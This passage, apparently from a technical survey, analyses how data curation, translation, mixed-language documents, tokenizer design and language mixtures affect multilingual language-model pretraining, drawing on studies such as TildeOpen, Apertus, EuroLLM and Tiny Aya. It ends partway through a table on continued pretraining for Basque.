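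For each language pair, DatologyAI compared three combinations: ordinary text in both languages, curated English with ordinary text in the other language, and curated text in both. The ordinary text came from public collections, including FineWeb2, that had already been filtered considerably. DatologyAI's curation combines quality filters, embedding-based selection and rewriting by language models, with different tools and settings for each language. The company doesn't disclose enough about it for others to reproduce it.

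The table shows results on translated tests of general knowledge, school science and reading comprehension. The English results cover only the first two.

| Change | Language tested | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| Curate the English text | The other language | 3.9% |
| Curate the other language, with English already curated | English | 1.2% |
| Curate both languages | The other language | 16.9% |

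These gains are percentages of the original score, so for a model that started at 40, they would be about 1.6, 0.5 and 6.8 points. Curating English helped 12 of the 13 other languages, all except Bengali, and curating the other language helped English in 12 of 13 pairs. Such consistent results are unlikely to be luck, even though the average gain in English is small.

Better English text improved results most in languages similar to English. The gain was about 8.6 percent for languages such as Spanish, French and German, and 3.9 percent for languages such as Hindi and Arabic. Curating each language's own text as well gave better results, even for the languages that gained most from English.

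DatologyAI attributes the 16.9 percent gain to language-specific curation, but the baseline models used uncurated text in both languages, so the gain includes the benefit of better English text. The paper gives the figure as a maximum in one place and compares it with an average in another. If it is an average, curating the other language as well improves on curating English alone by about 12 percent.

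The study doesn't include models trained only on English for comparison, so it can't show whether adding a second language made the models worse at English. It also doesn't cover languages with very little text. Hindi had the least text of the 13 languages, but its 25 billion tokens are still about 30 times as much as the Swahili text in the collection used for ATLAS.

In larger runs, DatologyAI trained models on a trillion tokens, less than 8 percent of which were in the 13 languages, or about 6 billion tokens per language. It reports that these models matched or beat public models trained with 4 to 10 times as much compute. The public models differ from DatologyAI's in much more than their data, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of curation than the bilingual experiments are.

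### Translating text from English

Translation can produce far more text than filtering because there is so much English text to translate. DatologyAI tested translation in Hindi, Bengali and Arabic. Adding translations of randomly chosen English documents improved the models only slightly, but adding translations of documents that a quality classifier had scored highly raised their results by 5.1 percent. The company's full curation process improved results even more.

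Translated text can be useful even when the translations are poor. Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, trained small models, with 124 to 774 million parameters, on English text that a free translation program had put into Indonesian or Tamil. The program's BLEU score, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a human one, was 38.7 for Indonesian and only 4.6 for Tamil. (BLEU counts matching words, so it is especially harsh on languages like Tamil that pack a lot of grammar into word endings.)

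Among models trained on translated text, larger ones were better at predicting text written by Indonesian and Tamil speakers, so they weren't just learning the translator's habits. Training them further on a smaller amount of native text improved them further. The best Tamil models, trained on 4.8 billion translated and 2.5 billion native tokens, had a lower loss than the best model trained on 5 billion native tokens. They had more training in total, but this is the relevant comparison for a language with no more native text available.

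A test of choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair shows why native text matters. In Indonesian, the largest model scored 57.4 percent when trained on native text alone, 49.7 on translations alone, and 54.5 on translations followed by native text. Guessing gives 50, so the model trained only on translations did no better than chance on this test. In Tamil, the scores were 70.9, 62.8 and 72.8, respectively. Velasco and Roque also found that detecting toxic comments, which depends on knowing what people in a culture find offensive, took more native text than the other tasks.

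These problems are easy to miss because the usual tests are also translations. In *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models*, researchers at Apple compared three sources of French text for a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on English and French. The translated text in the table came from a collection of educational web pages written in English.

| Source of French text | Translated reasoning tests | Native French questions | Regional knowledge |
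|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb2 | 53.7 | 60.2 | 31.5 |
| Translated from English | 54.2 | 54.5 | 29.6 |
| Best 10 percent of FineWeb2 | 55.5 | 61.7 | 32.8 |

The model trained on translations did slightly better than the one trained on ordinary French web pages on translated tests, but almost 6 points worse on questions first written in French, so translated tests alone might mislead a developer. Training on the best 10 percent of French web pages gave better results than either other source on all three measures, but few languages have enough text to discard 90 percent of it.

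Translated training text, like translated tests, keeps the subjects and assumptions of the English originals even when the translation is accurate. In another experiment by the Apple researchers, models trained on educational text translated from English into Chinese did worse on a Chinese exam than models trained on educational text from Chinese websites.

### Rewriting and back-translation

Language models can also rewrite existing text or produce new text, but even correct text from a model can teach too narrow a version of a language. DatologyAI used rewriting in several languages but doesn't report how much it contributed on its own. Velasco and Roque had a model simplify English text before translation, expecting this to reduce translation errors. Models trained on the simplified, translated text were worse at predicting native text, probably because simplification had cut the number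 of different words in the English text from 12.7 million to 9.6 million, including names, numbers and misspellings.

Translation into a low-resource language also requires a translator that can write it, and existing models are often worst at these languages. Back-translation reduces this problem by translating in the other direction. To improve translation from English into Odia, a developer has a model translate real Odia sentences into English. The developer then trains the model on the reversed pairs, with the flawed English as the input and the real Odia as the answer. The model learns to write Odia from real sentences because the translation mistakes are only in the English input.

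*Back-Translation Still Matters* (Bathla, Singla and Singla, 2026) compared back-translation with continuing to train a model on Odia or Swahili text. Starting from only 1,000 human-translated sentence pairs, back-translation scored 7.7 to 16.4 points higher on XCOMET-XXL, an automatic measure of translation quality. With a more careful method of producing the English sentences, it also beat a model trained on ten times as many human-translated pairs. The study measured only translation, so it doesn't show whether the models also became better at answering questions in Odia.

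### Parallel and mixed-language documents

A parallel document gives the same content in two languages, like a thesis with an abstract in both French and English. A code-switched document mixes languages without translating, like a forum thread where some people write in English and others in Spanish. Web collections contain both kinds by accident. *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (Shao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured what these documents contribute by removing them from the pretraining data.

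Researchers trained models with 1.35 billion parameters on English and one other language. Bilingual documents made up about 2 percent of the text. They trained one model on all the text, one without the bilingual documents, one with only the parallel documents put back, and one with only the code-switched documents put back. The table gives BLEU scores, averaged over translation into and out of English.

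| Training text | German | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| All documents | 20.4 | 19.6 | 27.0 |
| No bilingual documents | 9.8 | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| Only parallel documents put back | 19.2 | 18.7 | 25.8 |
| Only code-switched documents put back | 9.8 | 13.7 | 18.1 |

Translation scores roughly halved when the bilingual documents were missing, partly because the models often didn't switch languages. When asked to translate from English into German, the model without bilingual documents wrote German only 44 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for the model trained on everything. Putting back the parallel documents, about 0.3 percent of all the text, restored nearly all the lost quality.

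Shao and colleagues' conclusion that code-switched documents contribute little holds for German, but these documents recovered about half of the loss in Spanish and about a third in French.

Scores for other abilities, such as reasoning and language understanding, stayed about the same without bilingual documents. The score fell from 30.4 to 27.5 on one test in which the model reads a passage in one language and answers questions in another, but it didn't fall on a similar test. A model can apparently learn without translations that two languages express the same ideas, but it needs translations to learn which words correspond.

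Artificial code-switching has given better results. *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) reports that adding it to the training text improved transfer between languages more than adding 20 times as much monolingual text. In *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni*, Rooryck, Cai and colleagues (2026) used a language model to mix English, Dutch and Chinese in a 100-million-word collection. They trained small models first on sentences with individual words switched, then on text with whole sentences switched, and finally on ordinary documents. These models did better than models trained without mixing and represented translations of the same text more similarly, especially across different scripts.

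Artificial mixing may work better because it often replaces a word with its translation, which gives the model some of the same information as a parallel document. In a natural forum discussion, the Spanish comment usually differs in meaning from the English one. *A Two-Way Street* (2026), a survey of code-switching research, reports gains in Korean, Japanese and Indonesian from a method that starts with switched words, moves to switched sentences and ends with ordinary text.

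These results suggest looking for bilingual dictionaries, websites and official documents for languages with little text, since small amounts of parallel text can greatly improve translation. Shao and colleagues tested only large European languages written in Latin script, so the benefit for a language such as Odia could be larger or smaller.

### Limited capacity or poor data?

Researchers disagree about whether the curse of multilinguality comes from models' limited capacity or from poor-quality text. If the text is the cause, better filtering could let the same model learn more languages, whereas limited capacity would require larger models or fewer languages.

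*When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2023) reports the largest set of experiments pointing to limited model capacity as a cause of harm from adding languages. It trained over 8,400 models covering some 250 languages. Adding text in other languages consistently hurt performance in high-resource languages, in some cases as much as removing over 85 percent of their own text. The models had at most 45 million parameters, which left little capacity for many languages. Experiments that change only the model provide more direct evidence. In the mixture-of-experts study by Dag and colleagues, adding experts reduced the harm from extra languages by 83 percent with the text unchanged, so data quality can't explain the reduction.

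The Apple study is the most direct test of the data's effect, because it compares bilingual models with models trained on one language. With ordinary web text, a model trained half on English and half on French scored 53.5 on English reasoning tests, while one trained only on English scored 56.3. The researchers then used high-quality English text and its French translation, so that both languages had equally good material. After about 200 billion tokens, the bilingual model was within 1 percent of the English one.

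After only about 30 billion tokens, however, the bilingual model was still 2 to 2.5 percent behind. This was a substitution study, so the bilingual model had trained on half as much English, and that shortage is enough to explain the early gap. Because the study used translations, the same facts also appeared in both languages, which makes them easier to learn than they would be from unrelated French and English pages.

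*Multilingual Pretraining Using a Large Corpus Machine-Translated from a Single Source Language* (2024) found much the same with up to four languages. Its models all trained on 515 billion tokens, and adding French, German and Spanish translations of the English text did not significantly reduce performance in the languages already present. All four languages are European and have good translation systems.

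Messmer and colleagues compared models trained on 119 billion tokens of a single language (Chinese, German, French, Arabic or Danish) with models trained on that amount of each of the five. Adding the other four languages lowered the average French score on nine tests from 33.3 to 32.9 when the text was unfiltered, but raised it from 34.5 to 35.2 when all the text was filtered. German, Arabic and Danish showed the same pattern, but Chinese did not. The changes are less than a point and come from single training runs, and the five-language models also received five times as much training.

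DatologyAI goes further and concludes from its study that the curse results from correctable faults in the data. Its experiments don't establish this. The controlled experiments used only models with 3 billion parameters, each trained on two languages, and a model of that size probably has plenty of room for both. The experiments show that better text improves a model, but that would be true whether or not capacity also matters.

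The two explanations are compatible. Poor text takes up capacity that a model could use for something else, so cleaning the text and enlarging the model can both reduce the same harm. Foroutan and colleagues blame limited capacity for losses when languages keep their natural shares of the data, and noisy text for losses when temperature sampling repeats the smallest languages many times.

Which cause matters more probably depends on the situation. Model size is likely to matter more for a small model that has to learn hundreds of languages. With a few languages that have plenty of text, as in the Apple and Messmer studies, filtering can remove most or all of the harm. Nobody has settled how much each cause contributes between these two cases. That would take an experiment that varies model size, number of languages and text quality independently. Low-resource languages would be the hardest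 to include, because they rarely have enough good text to train a high-quality version of the model for comparison.

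## Complete pretraining runs aimed at equal performance

A developer who trains a full-size model has to choose the tokenizer, data mixture, repetition limit and order of the text together, and usually gets only one attempt. Most companies disclose little about these choices, but a few groups that build models for many languages have published theirs. The most explicit attempt at equality is TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model from the Latvian company Tilde. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe in *TildeOpen LLM* how they trained it on 2 trillion tokens in 34 European languages.

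They divided the languages into 17 focus languages, which they wanted the model to support equally, and 17 others. Latvian, Estonian, Ukrainian and German are among the focus languages. The others include English and several languages with very little text, such as Irish, Maltese and Latgalian, a regional language of Latvia.

### A tokenizer with equal costs

Because a byte-pair tokenizer favours the languages that dominate its sample of text, Tilde's researchers adjusted the sample until the focus languages came out even:

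1. Build a tokenizer with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens from a sample of text in all the languages.
2. Take a set of sentences with translations into the focus languages, split them with the tokenizer, and count the tokens in each language.
3. Give a larger share of the sample to languages that need more tokens than the others, and a smaller share to those that need fewer.
4. Build a new tokenizer from the adjusted sample and count again. Repeat until the same content takes a similar number of tokens in each language.

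Suppose the first tokenizer needs 30,000 tokens for the German sentences and 42,000 for the Latvian ones. With more Latvian in the sample, common Latvian word endings appear often enough to become tokens. The Latvian count might fall to 36,000 while the German count rises to 32,000, because the vocabulary has a fixed size and the new Latvian tokens replace some German ones. Further rounds would bring the two counts closer.

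The final sample contained about 3 billion bytes of text in the focus languages, or 176 million each on average. English received 200 million, and most of the other languages, including Irish and Maltese, received 20 million each. The focus languages had nearly equal token counts on a separate set of translated sentences. The procedure was not designed to equalise token counts for the other languages, so some of the smallest may still need more tokens for the same content.

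Unequal token counts raise costs and shorten the usable context, but it is unclear whether they also make a model's answers worse. Bergmanis and colleagues didn't train a second model with a conventional tokenizer, so their results can't show how much the equal counts contributed. Longpre and colleagues measured higher loss with a shared vocabulary, which suggests that the choice of vocabulary matters, but a vocabulary can suit a language badly for reasons other than token count.

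Developers can also build equality into the algorithm itself. *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (Foroutan, Meister and colleagues, 2025) proposes joining the pair that most shortens the text of whichever language is currently worst off, rather than the most frequent pair in the whole sample. The paper measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes and which is 0 when every language needs the same number of tokens for the same content. The method lowered the coefficient by up to 89 percent compared with the ordinary algorithm and made the tokenized text only slightly longer overall.

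### How much text each language received

Tilde's researchers repeated scarce text up to about 2.5 times. The table shows the amounts for some of the languages, in billions of tokens.

| Language | Unique text | Text used in training | Times repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 397.4 | 397.4 | 1 |
| German | 176.6 | 176.6 | 1 |
| Lithuanian | 18.0 | 26.1 | 1.45 |
| Estonian | 15.4 | 26.1 | 1.70 |
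| Latvian | 9.8 | 22.9 | 2.35 |
| Macedonian | 3.6 | 8.4 | 2.33 |
| Maltese | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.16 |
| Latgalian | 0.01 | 0.03 | 2.34 |

Eight languages, including Lithuanian and Estonian, reached 26.1 billion tokens, the same amount as Swedish. Smaller languages reached the repetition limit before they got to that amount. The limit is stricter than the four epochs many developers accept, because the researchers wanted to keep some text for later training on long documents. A low limit also reduces the risk that the model memorises and reproduces documents.

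Repetition added only 116 billion tokens, about 6 percent of the whole run, but reduced the ratio of English to Latvian text from 41:1 to 17:1. English made up 20 percent of the training tokens, a small share for a model of this kind. According to Bergmanis and colleagues, the training data for an earlier version of EuroLLM, another European model, was about 50 percent English and 9 percent smaller European languages combined.

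### The three phases

To bring the languages closer to equality, the researchers changed the mixture twice during training:

- For the first 7.5 percent of training (150 billion tokens), the languages had equal shares.
- For the next 67.5 percent (1.35 trillion tokens), the shares were closer to the natural amounts of text.
- For the last 25 percent (500 billion tokens), the shares were equal again.

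The phases change when the model reads each language, but not how much of it. Splitting the 650 billion tokens of the two equal phases evenly among 34 languages, program code, mathematics and translated text would give each about 18 billion. Latvian would then appear mostly at the beginning and end of training, with only about 5 billion of its 22.9 billion tokens in the middle. English would have around 380 billion tokens in the middle phase, more than a quarter of that phase's tokens. Eight languages have fewer than 18 billion tokens even after repetition, including Maltese with 1.1 billion, so the shares can't have been fully equal.

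Ending with equal shares could help because a model tends to lose some ability in a language that becomes rare in the mixture. Bergmanis and colleagues credit their sampling strategy for the model's good results, but no experiment isolates the schedule's effect. The run took about 1.5 million GPU-hours, and they say that much computation ruled out meaningful ablation studies, in which researchers repeat a run with one choice changed. When Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues compared four schedules under controlled conditions, staged training brought no lasting gain outside English, although none of the schedules ended with a long phase of equal shares.

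### What TildeOpen gained and lost

The researchers compared TildeOpen with three models of similar size: Google's Gemma 2, a preview version of EuroLLM-22B, and ALIA, a Spanish model with 40 billion parameters. The table shows average scores across languages.

| Test | TildeOpen | Gemma 2 27B | EuroLLM-22B preview | ALIA-40B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 99.0 | 95.7 | 96.4 | 96.7 |
| Reading comprehension | 84.7 | 79.5 | 82.5 | 76.8 |
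| School science, translated | 65.3 | 72.4 | 65.6 | 65.9 |
| MMLU, translated | 59.9 | 69.3 | 59.3 | 60.7 |
| National school exams | 66.6 | 71.2 | 62.5 | 62.7 |

TildeOpen made about a quarter as many mistakes as Gemma 2 on the grammar test, which checks whether a model ranks a correct sentence above an incorrect one. It had the best grammar score in 20 of 23 languages. In reading comprehension it came second in a few large languages, slightly behind Gemma 2 in English and behind EuroLLM in German, French and Spanish. It therefore seems to have lost little in high-resource languages on this test.

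Gemma 2 did much better on tests that require knowledge, leading by 9.4 points on MMLU and 4.6 points on school exams written in each country's own language. The smaller lead on the exams may reflect MMLU's American content, or the difficulty of reading questions that aren't translations. Bergmanis and colleagues note that TildeOpen matched EuroLLM on MMLU with half its training text, and ALIA with less than a third, so more text alone doesn't guarantee more knowledge. They can't explain why Gemma 2 was so far ahead. They report these results only as averages over languages, so it's unclear how much of the shortfall is in English.

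TildeOpen compared more favourably with other models at predicting text. The researchers calculated perplexity per character instead of per token because the models use different tokenizers. TildeOpen's perplexity was 13.8 percent lower than Gemma 2's in the Baltic languages, 11.2 percent lower in the Finno-Ugric ones and 4.6 percent lower in the West Germanic ones. It was also lower than the other two models' in every language family tested.

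Professional editors then marked mistakes in texts the models had written in Latvian and Estonian. In Latvian, TildeOpen made fewer than one mistake per 100 words, EuroLLM about three and Gemma 2 almost ten. In Estonian, TildeOpen made a little over half as many mistakes as EuroLLM and less than a third as many as Gemma 2. The review was small, with two editors per language and 2,100 to 4,000 words from each model, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. A company that needs publishable Latvian could reasonably prefer TildeOpen and supply the facts from its own documents.

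TildeOpen was not yet a chat assistant in these tests. To see how it would respond to fine-tuning, the researchers trained it and EuroLLM on the same 462 million tokens of translation examples. On COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, TildeOpen averaged 0.834 and EuroLLM 0.825. TildeOpen led by 0.009 when translating from English and by 0.012 from Lithuanian. The difference can't be due to different fine-tuning data, but it could be due to the different text the models were pretrained on.

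### Natural shares in Apertus

Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) took nearly the opposite approach to scarce text in *Apertus*, which presents two models from Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre. They trained the models, which have 8 and 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. About 40 percent of the text was not in English, and they kept the languages in their natural proportions.

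Keeping those proportions meant discarding scarce text. For the 20 non-English languages with the most text, the developers kept the best third of the documents in the early stages of training and the best tenth in the later ones. For the remaining languages, they kept the same fractions but chose the documents at random instead of by quality, so that these languages' share of the training data would not grow. If a language had 0.5 billion tokens, about 0.17 billion would be available in the early stages and 0.05 billion in the later ones. Tilde's approach would have used all 0.5 billion more than twice.

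As in the experiments with 400 languages, natural shares leave most of the 1,811 languages with very little text. The developers tested 94 languages. The dataset sizes suggest that multilingual web text fell from about 41 percent of the mixture in the first stage to about a third in the last two stages, as the developers added more mathematics and code.

They chose among four existing tokenizers to get a fairer one. Mistral's tokenizer had the lowest Gini coefficient on translated sentences in 55 languages. It split text about as efficiently as Gemma 2's tokenizer, though its vocabulary was half the size.

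Unlike Tilde, the Apertus team tested some of its data choices on small models. The team continued training a partly trained model with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from different mixtures. Replacing 30 percent of the original mixture with educational English text raised the average English score from 45.2 to 46.2. The multilingual score also rose, from 44.3 to 44.6, even though the new mixture contained less text in other languages. The multilingual gain is small enough to be noise, but the extra English did not visibly reduce performance in other languages.

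Before fine-tuning, Apertus-70B scored 69.8 on XCOPA, a test of everyday cause and effect in languages other than English, compared with 66.7 for Llama 3.1 70B and 68.2 for Qwen2.5-72B. On WinoGrande, an English test of working out what a pronoun refers to, Apertus scored 73.3, compared with 79.4 for Llama and 78.0 for Qwen. These results are consistent with a tradeoff between English and other languages, but the three models differ in much more than the share of each language in their training data.

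### Scores in English and other European languages

*EuroLLM-22B* (2026) describes a model trained on about 4 trillion tokens in 35 languages, including all 24 official languages of the European Union. Training also had three phases, but the last one used the best text instead of equalising the languages. The report gives test scores for many models in English and in EU languages. In the table, the first figure is the English score and the second is the average over the EU languages that the test covers. The translation column gives COMET scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

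| Model | MMLU | School science | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-22B | 69.8 / 65.6 | 89.8 / 84.1 | 83.9 |
| Apertus-70B | 67.9 / 61.7 | 84.7 / 79.6 | 76.0 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 80.1 / 68.2 | 93.6 / 79.8 | 74.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 80.4 / 75.8 | 93.5 / 90.8 | 84.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 84.0 / 79.9 | 95.2 / 93.1 | 81.8 |

EuroLLM was designed for European languages, but its parity ratio on MMLU is 0.94, the same as Gemma 3's and slightly below Qwen 3's 0.95. Gemma and Qwen also score higher in the EU languages than EuroLLM does in English, so on this test EuroLLM is no more useful to someone asking a factual question in Danish or Greek.

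OLMo, an American model whose developers concentrated on English, has a much worse ratio of 0.85. It still answers more MMLU questions correctly in the EU languages than EuroLLM does, because its English score is much higher, but its translations are far worse. EuroLLM translates about as well as Gemma 3 and better than Qwen 3, despite scoring well below both in the other two columns.

### Cohere's Tiny Aya

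Equal performance should be hardest to achieve in a small model. *Tiny Aya* (Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with only 3.35 billion parameters that Cohere trained on 6 trillion tokens in 70 languages.

To build the tokenizer, they grouped languages that share a family and a script. They multiplied each language's weight in the training data by a weight for its group, then rescaled the products to add up to 1. A small language in an underrepresented group could therefore have a larger share of the tokenizer's sample than its amount of text would give it. They used the same groups to balance low-resource languages in pretraining. The vocabulary has 262,000 tokens, twice as many as TildeOpen's. This makes room for more scripts, but the vocabulary takes up half a billion parameters, about 15 percent of the model.

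The table gives the average score across languages, with the standard deviation in brackets to show how much scores vary between languages. The translation scores use ChrF, which compares short sequences of characters, so they aren't comparable with those in the previous table.

| Test | Tiny Aya | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended requests, 66 languages | 86.9 (6.2) | 77.6 (24.9) | 81.1 (18.3) |
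| Translation, 55 languages | 46.0 (10.4) | 41.9 (13.2) | 40.1 (14.0) |
| School mathematics, 35 languages | 52.8 (11.7) | 55.4 (26.5) | 62.5 (26.7) |
| Global-MMLU, 42 languages | 44.9 (7.3) | 45.3 (6.6) | 54.8 (10.3) |

Tiny Aya's performance varies much less across languages than its competitors' does, both in mathematics and on open-ended requests graded by GPT-4.1. It solved 39.2 percent of the mathematics problems in African languages, compared with 17.6 percent for Gemma 3 and 20.9 percent for Qwen 3.5. But its overall average in mathematics was lower than Gemma's, so it must have been further behind in the remaining languages. If a quarter of the languages in the test were African, Tiny Aya would trail Gemma by about 11 points in the others. Tiny Aya is therefore more even partly because it scores lower in well-served languages.

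In translation, Tiny Aya beat Gemma 3 in 46 of 55 languages, but it fell behind in high-resource European languages and Thai. It had no advantage over Gemma 3 on Global-MMLU. A few weeks later, Alibaba released Qwen 3.5, which supports 201 languages and dialects. Its Global-MMLU scores varied more across languages than Tiny Aya's but were almost 10 points higher on average, so it is probably the better model for most of the languages in the test.

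The model still works better in English than in many of the languages it was built for. On questions about everyday life in different countries, it answered more accurately in English than in the local language, especially for Africa and South Asia. Cohere also released three regional versions, which improved translation from English by an average of 5.5 ChrF points into South Asian languages but only 1.7 into African ones. Two of the three do not support African languages.

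Shrinking the model to run on a phone also makes its performance slightly less equal across languages. Developers shrink a model by storing its parameters with less precision, which lowered Tiny Aya's average score on open-ended requests by 1.4 points in the format that Cohere considers the best compromise. Languages with little text on the web generally lost more than those with a lot, though the loss levelled off among the languages with the least text.

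In a later test, *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) found that Tiny Aya was strongly skewed towards the languages with the most resources and did poorly in those with low or medium resources. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the test includes languages outside Tiny Aya's 70, such as Belarusian, Bhojpuri and Abkhaz, and a model can perform fairly evenly across the languages its developers chose but poorly in others.

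Cohere has since extended the family with a model that reasons before it answers. The model's training data covers 44 languages plus English, but the reasoning in that data is always in English, according to Cohere Labs' *Model Card for Tiny Aya En-Thinker*.

### Which choice made the difference?

The four projects differ too much for their scores to show which method of dividing the text works best. The table estimates each project's pretraining computation, using the usual rule of 6 operations per parameter per token, and compares it with TildeOpen's.

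| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Computation | Treatment of languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya | 3.35 billion | 6 trillion | 0.3 | Balanced by family and script |
| TildeOpen | 30 billion | 2 trillion | 1 | Scarce text repeated, equal shares at the start and end |
| EuroLLM-22B | 22.6 billion | 4 trillion | 1.5 | About half English in an earlier version |
| Apertus-70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 17.5 | Natural shares, about 40% non-English |

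Training Apertus took about 17 times as much computation as training TildeOpen. If Apertus answered more factual questions correctly in Latvian, the extra computation could be the reason, even if natural shares were the worse choice. Model size can also change the gap between languages, as it did for the Qwen models in the agent tests by Caciolai and colleagues.

Fine-tuning can also reverse a ranking. EuroLLM's developers fine-tuned their 22-billion-parameter model again with better examples, starting from a similar pretrained model. Its MMLU score rose from 65.3 to 69.8 in English and from 61.2 to 65.6 in the EU languages. Apertus-70B scores 61.7 in the EU languages, so EuroLLM went from slightly behind it to about 4 points ahead. Without fine-tuning, Apertus-70B is still the stronger model, so someone who compared only the fine-tuned versions might wrongly credit EuroLLM's pretraining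 mixture for its lead.

Apertus's own translation scores raise a similar doubt. On the translation test in the EuroLLM comparison, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 81.5, but the 70-billion-parameter version scored only 76.0. Both were trained on 15 trillion tokens of largely the same data, so the language mixture is unlikely to have caused the gap.

Testing one choice at a time would take far less computation than another full run. To test Tilde's schedule, a developer could train two models with 1.5 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, one with the three phases and one with the text shuffled evenly throughout. Training each model would take about 0.25% of the computation used for TildeOpen. The developer would also have to shrink the datasets in proportion, as Zhou and colleagues did, so that the small models repeat the Latvian text as often as the large one.

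## Adding languages to an existing model

Few universities or companies can afford a full pretraining run, but many can download a finished model and train it further on text in the languages it lacks. In this continued pretraining, the model again learns to predict the next token but starts with the grammar, facts and reasoning skills it already has. The main danger is forgetting. Training on Hausa, for example, changes the same parameters the model uses for English, so its English can get worse while its Hausa improves.

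A developer usually goes through five steps:

1. Choose a base model and record its scores, both in the new languages and in those that need protecting.
2. Add tokens to the vocabulary if the tokenizer splits the new languages into too many pieces.
3. Mix the new text with replay, which is text similar to what the model originally trained on.
4. Set the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters.
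5. Test old and new languages at regular intervals, and change the mixture if an old language falls too far.

### Continue or start again?

Longpre and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter models, each on a single language, starting either from random parameters or from a model already trained on 420 languages with UniMax. The models with the multilingual start were better at first, but those that started from random parameters overtook them after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. A developer who can train on fewer than 144 billion tokens should therefore start from the multilingual model, and one who can train on more than 283 billion should start from random parameters.

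Low-resource languages have far less text than that. Training would take 187 passes through all the Swahili in the researchers' collection to reach even the lower figure.

The range applies to models with 2 billion parameters. According to the study's formula, the computation needed to reach the crossover grows with the number of parameters to the power 1.65, so doubling the model's size raises the number of tokens needed by about 57 percent. The paper prints this formula with two different constants, which give about 206 billion and 1.9 trillion tokens for a 2-billion-parameter model. Only the 206 billion figure fits the measured range.

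The crossover also depends on the base model, and a stronger one would probably stay ahead for longer. The experiment compared losses only in the target language, so it didn't measure how much worse the continued models became at English.

### Choosing a base model

In *AfriqueLLM*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained several open models on the same 25 billion tokens, mostly in 20 African languages. English, French, Portuguese and Arabic each made up about 4 percent of the text, and code and mathematics together made up another 8 percent. The table gives average scores before and after training. The African average includes translation, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two.

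| Base model | African languages | English | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.3 / 49.4 | 68.1 / 60.6 | 55.0 / 49.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 40.3 / 47.9 | 59.1 / 56.6 | 49.6 / 45.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 54.8 / 58.8 | 76.9 / 71.2 | 66.5 / 64.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 33.5 / 59.1 | 78.1 / 78.7 | 73.9 / 71.0 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 40.3 / 63.6 | 83.4 / 79.9 | 76.7 / 74.1 |

Qwen 3 8B started with the lowest score in the African languages and finished with the second-highest, without getting worse in English. Gemma 3 12B gained 4 points in the African languages but lost almost 6 in English. All the models trained on the same share of English, so that share alone doesn't determine how much a model forgets. Yu and colleagues didn't train a version without data from the four high-resource languages, so we can't tell how much of the models' English that data preserved.

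One study comparing two model families concludes that a base model's general ability matters more than whether it already knows the new languages, but the families differ in too many other ways for the comparison to establish this. A comparison within one family suggests that prior knowledge of the languages does help. Qwen 3.5 4B, which supports more languages than Qwen 3 4B, scored 57.1 after adaptation, against 54.9 for the older model.

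A larger model may also make adaptation unnecessary. The unadapted Gemma 3 27B scored 60.7 in the African languages, higher than every adapted model except the 14-billion-parameter Qwen.

### Extending the vocabulary

If the old tokenizer splits words in the new language into many pieces, every sentence takes more computation to process, as *Modular Monolingual Adaptation using Pretrained Language Models* (2026) notes. The developer can add tokens for common words and endings. Each new token needs its own embedding, and a common starting value is the average of the embeddings of the pieces the token replaces. *Effective vocabulary expansion of multilingual language models for extremely low-resource languages* (2026) proposes a new method for choosing these starting values.

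Adding 20,000 tokens to a model with 4,096-dimensional embeddings adds 82 million parameters, or 164 million if the model has separate tables for input and output embeddings. The larger figure is about 2 percent of an 8-billion-parameter model. If the new tokens reduce a language's average from three tokens per word to two, the same text takes a third fewer tokens in both training and generation.

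A tokenizer may never use some of the tokens added for a new language. Many tokenizers first cut text into word-like chunks, and no token can cross a cut. If the cutting rules suit English but break up words in another script, added tokens that span those breaks go unused. *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer* (2026) reports this kind of failure in Nepali and tests a repair that preserves English. A developer should check the token counts on real text before any training.

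Extending the vocabulary is often unnecessary when the model already handles the script. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) kept the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 2 unchanged and still improved the model in Basque, Arabic and Indonesian.

### How forgetting shows

When a model forgets languages it had already learned, the loss can be obvious. *MEUSLI* (2026) describes a 28-language speech recognition system whose word error rate in Spanish rose from 4 to 90 percent after further training on Ukrainian alone. Replaying just 1,000 recordings per language restored performance in the old languages almost to its original level, and the system still learned Ukrainian.

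The damage from training a model on a new language can be hard to see, as Elhady and colleagues found when they trained models on a new language with and without English. When English was included, it made up 20 percent of the training tokens. They tested the models on exam and reading questions in the new language, and on puzzles without words, which measure whether a model can still learn a task from examples. In one puzzle, the model is given three lists of numbers, each followed by its largest number, and must give the largest number in a fourth list.

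| Base model and new language | New language: before | With English | Without | Puzzles: before | With English | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Basque | 27.4 | 34.1 | 28.9 | 44.7 | 43.4 | 20.1 |
| Llama 2 13B, Basque | 29.5 | 42.5 | 35.2 | 49.2 | 47.8 | 29.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Basque | 42.3 | 55.8 | 54.8 | 41.3 | 42.0 | 41.2 |
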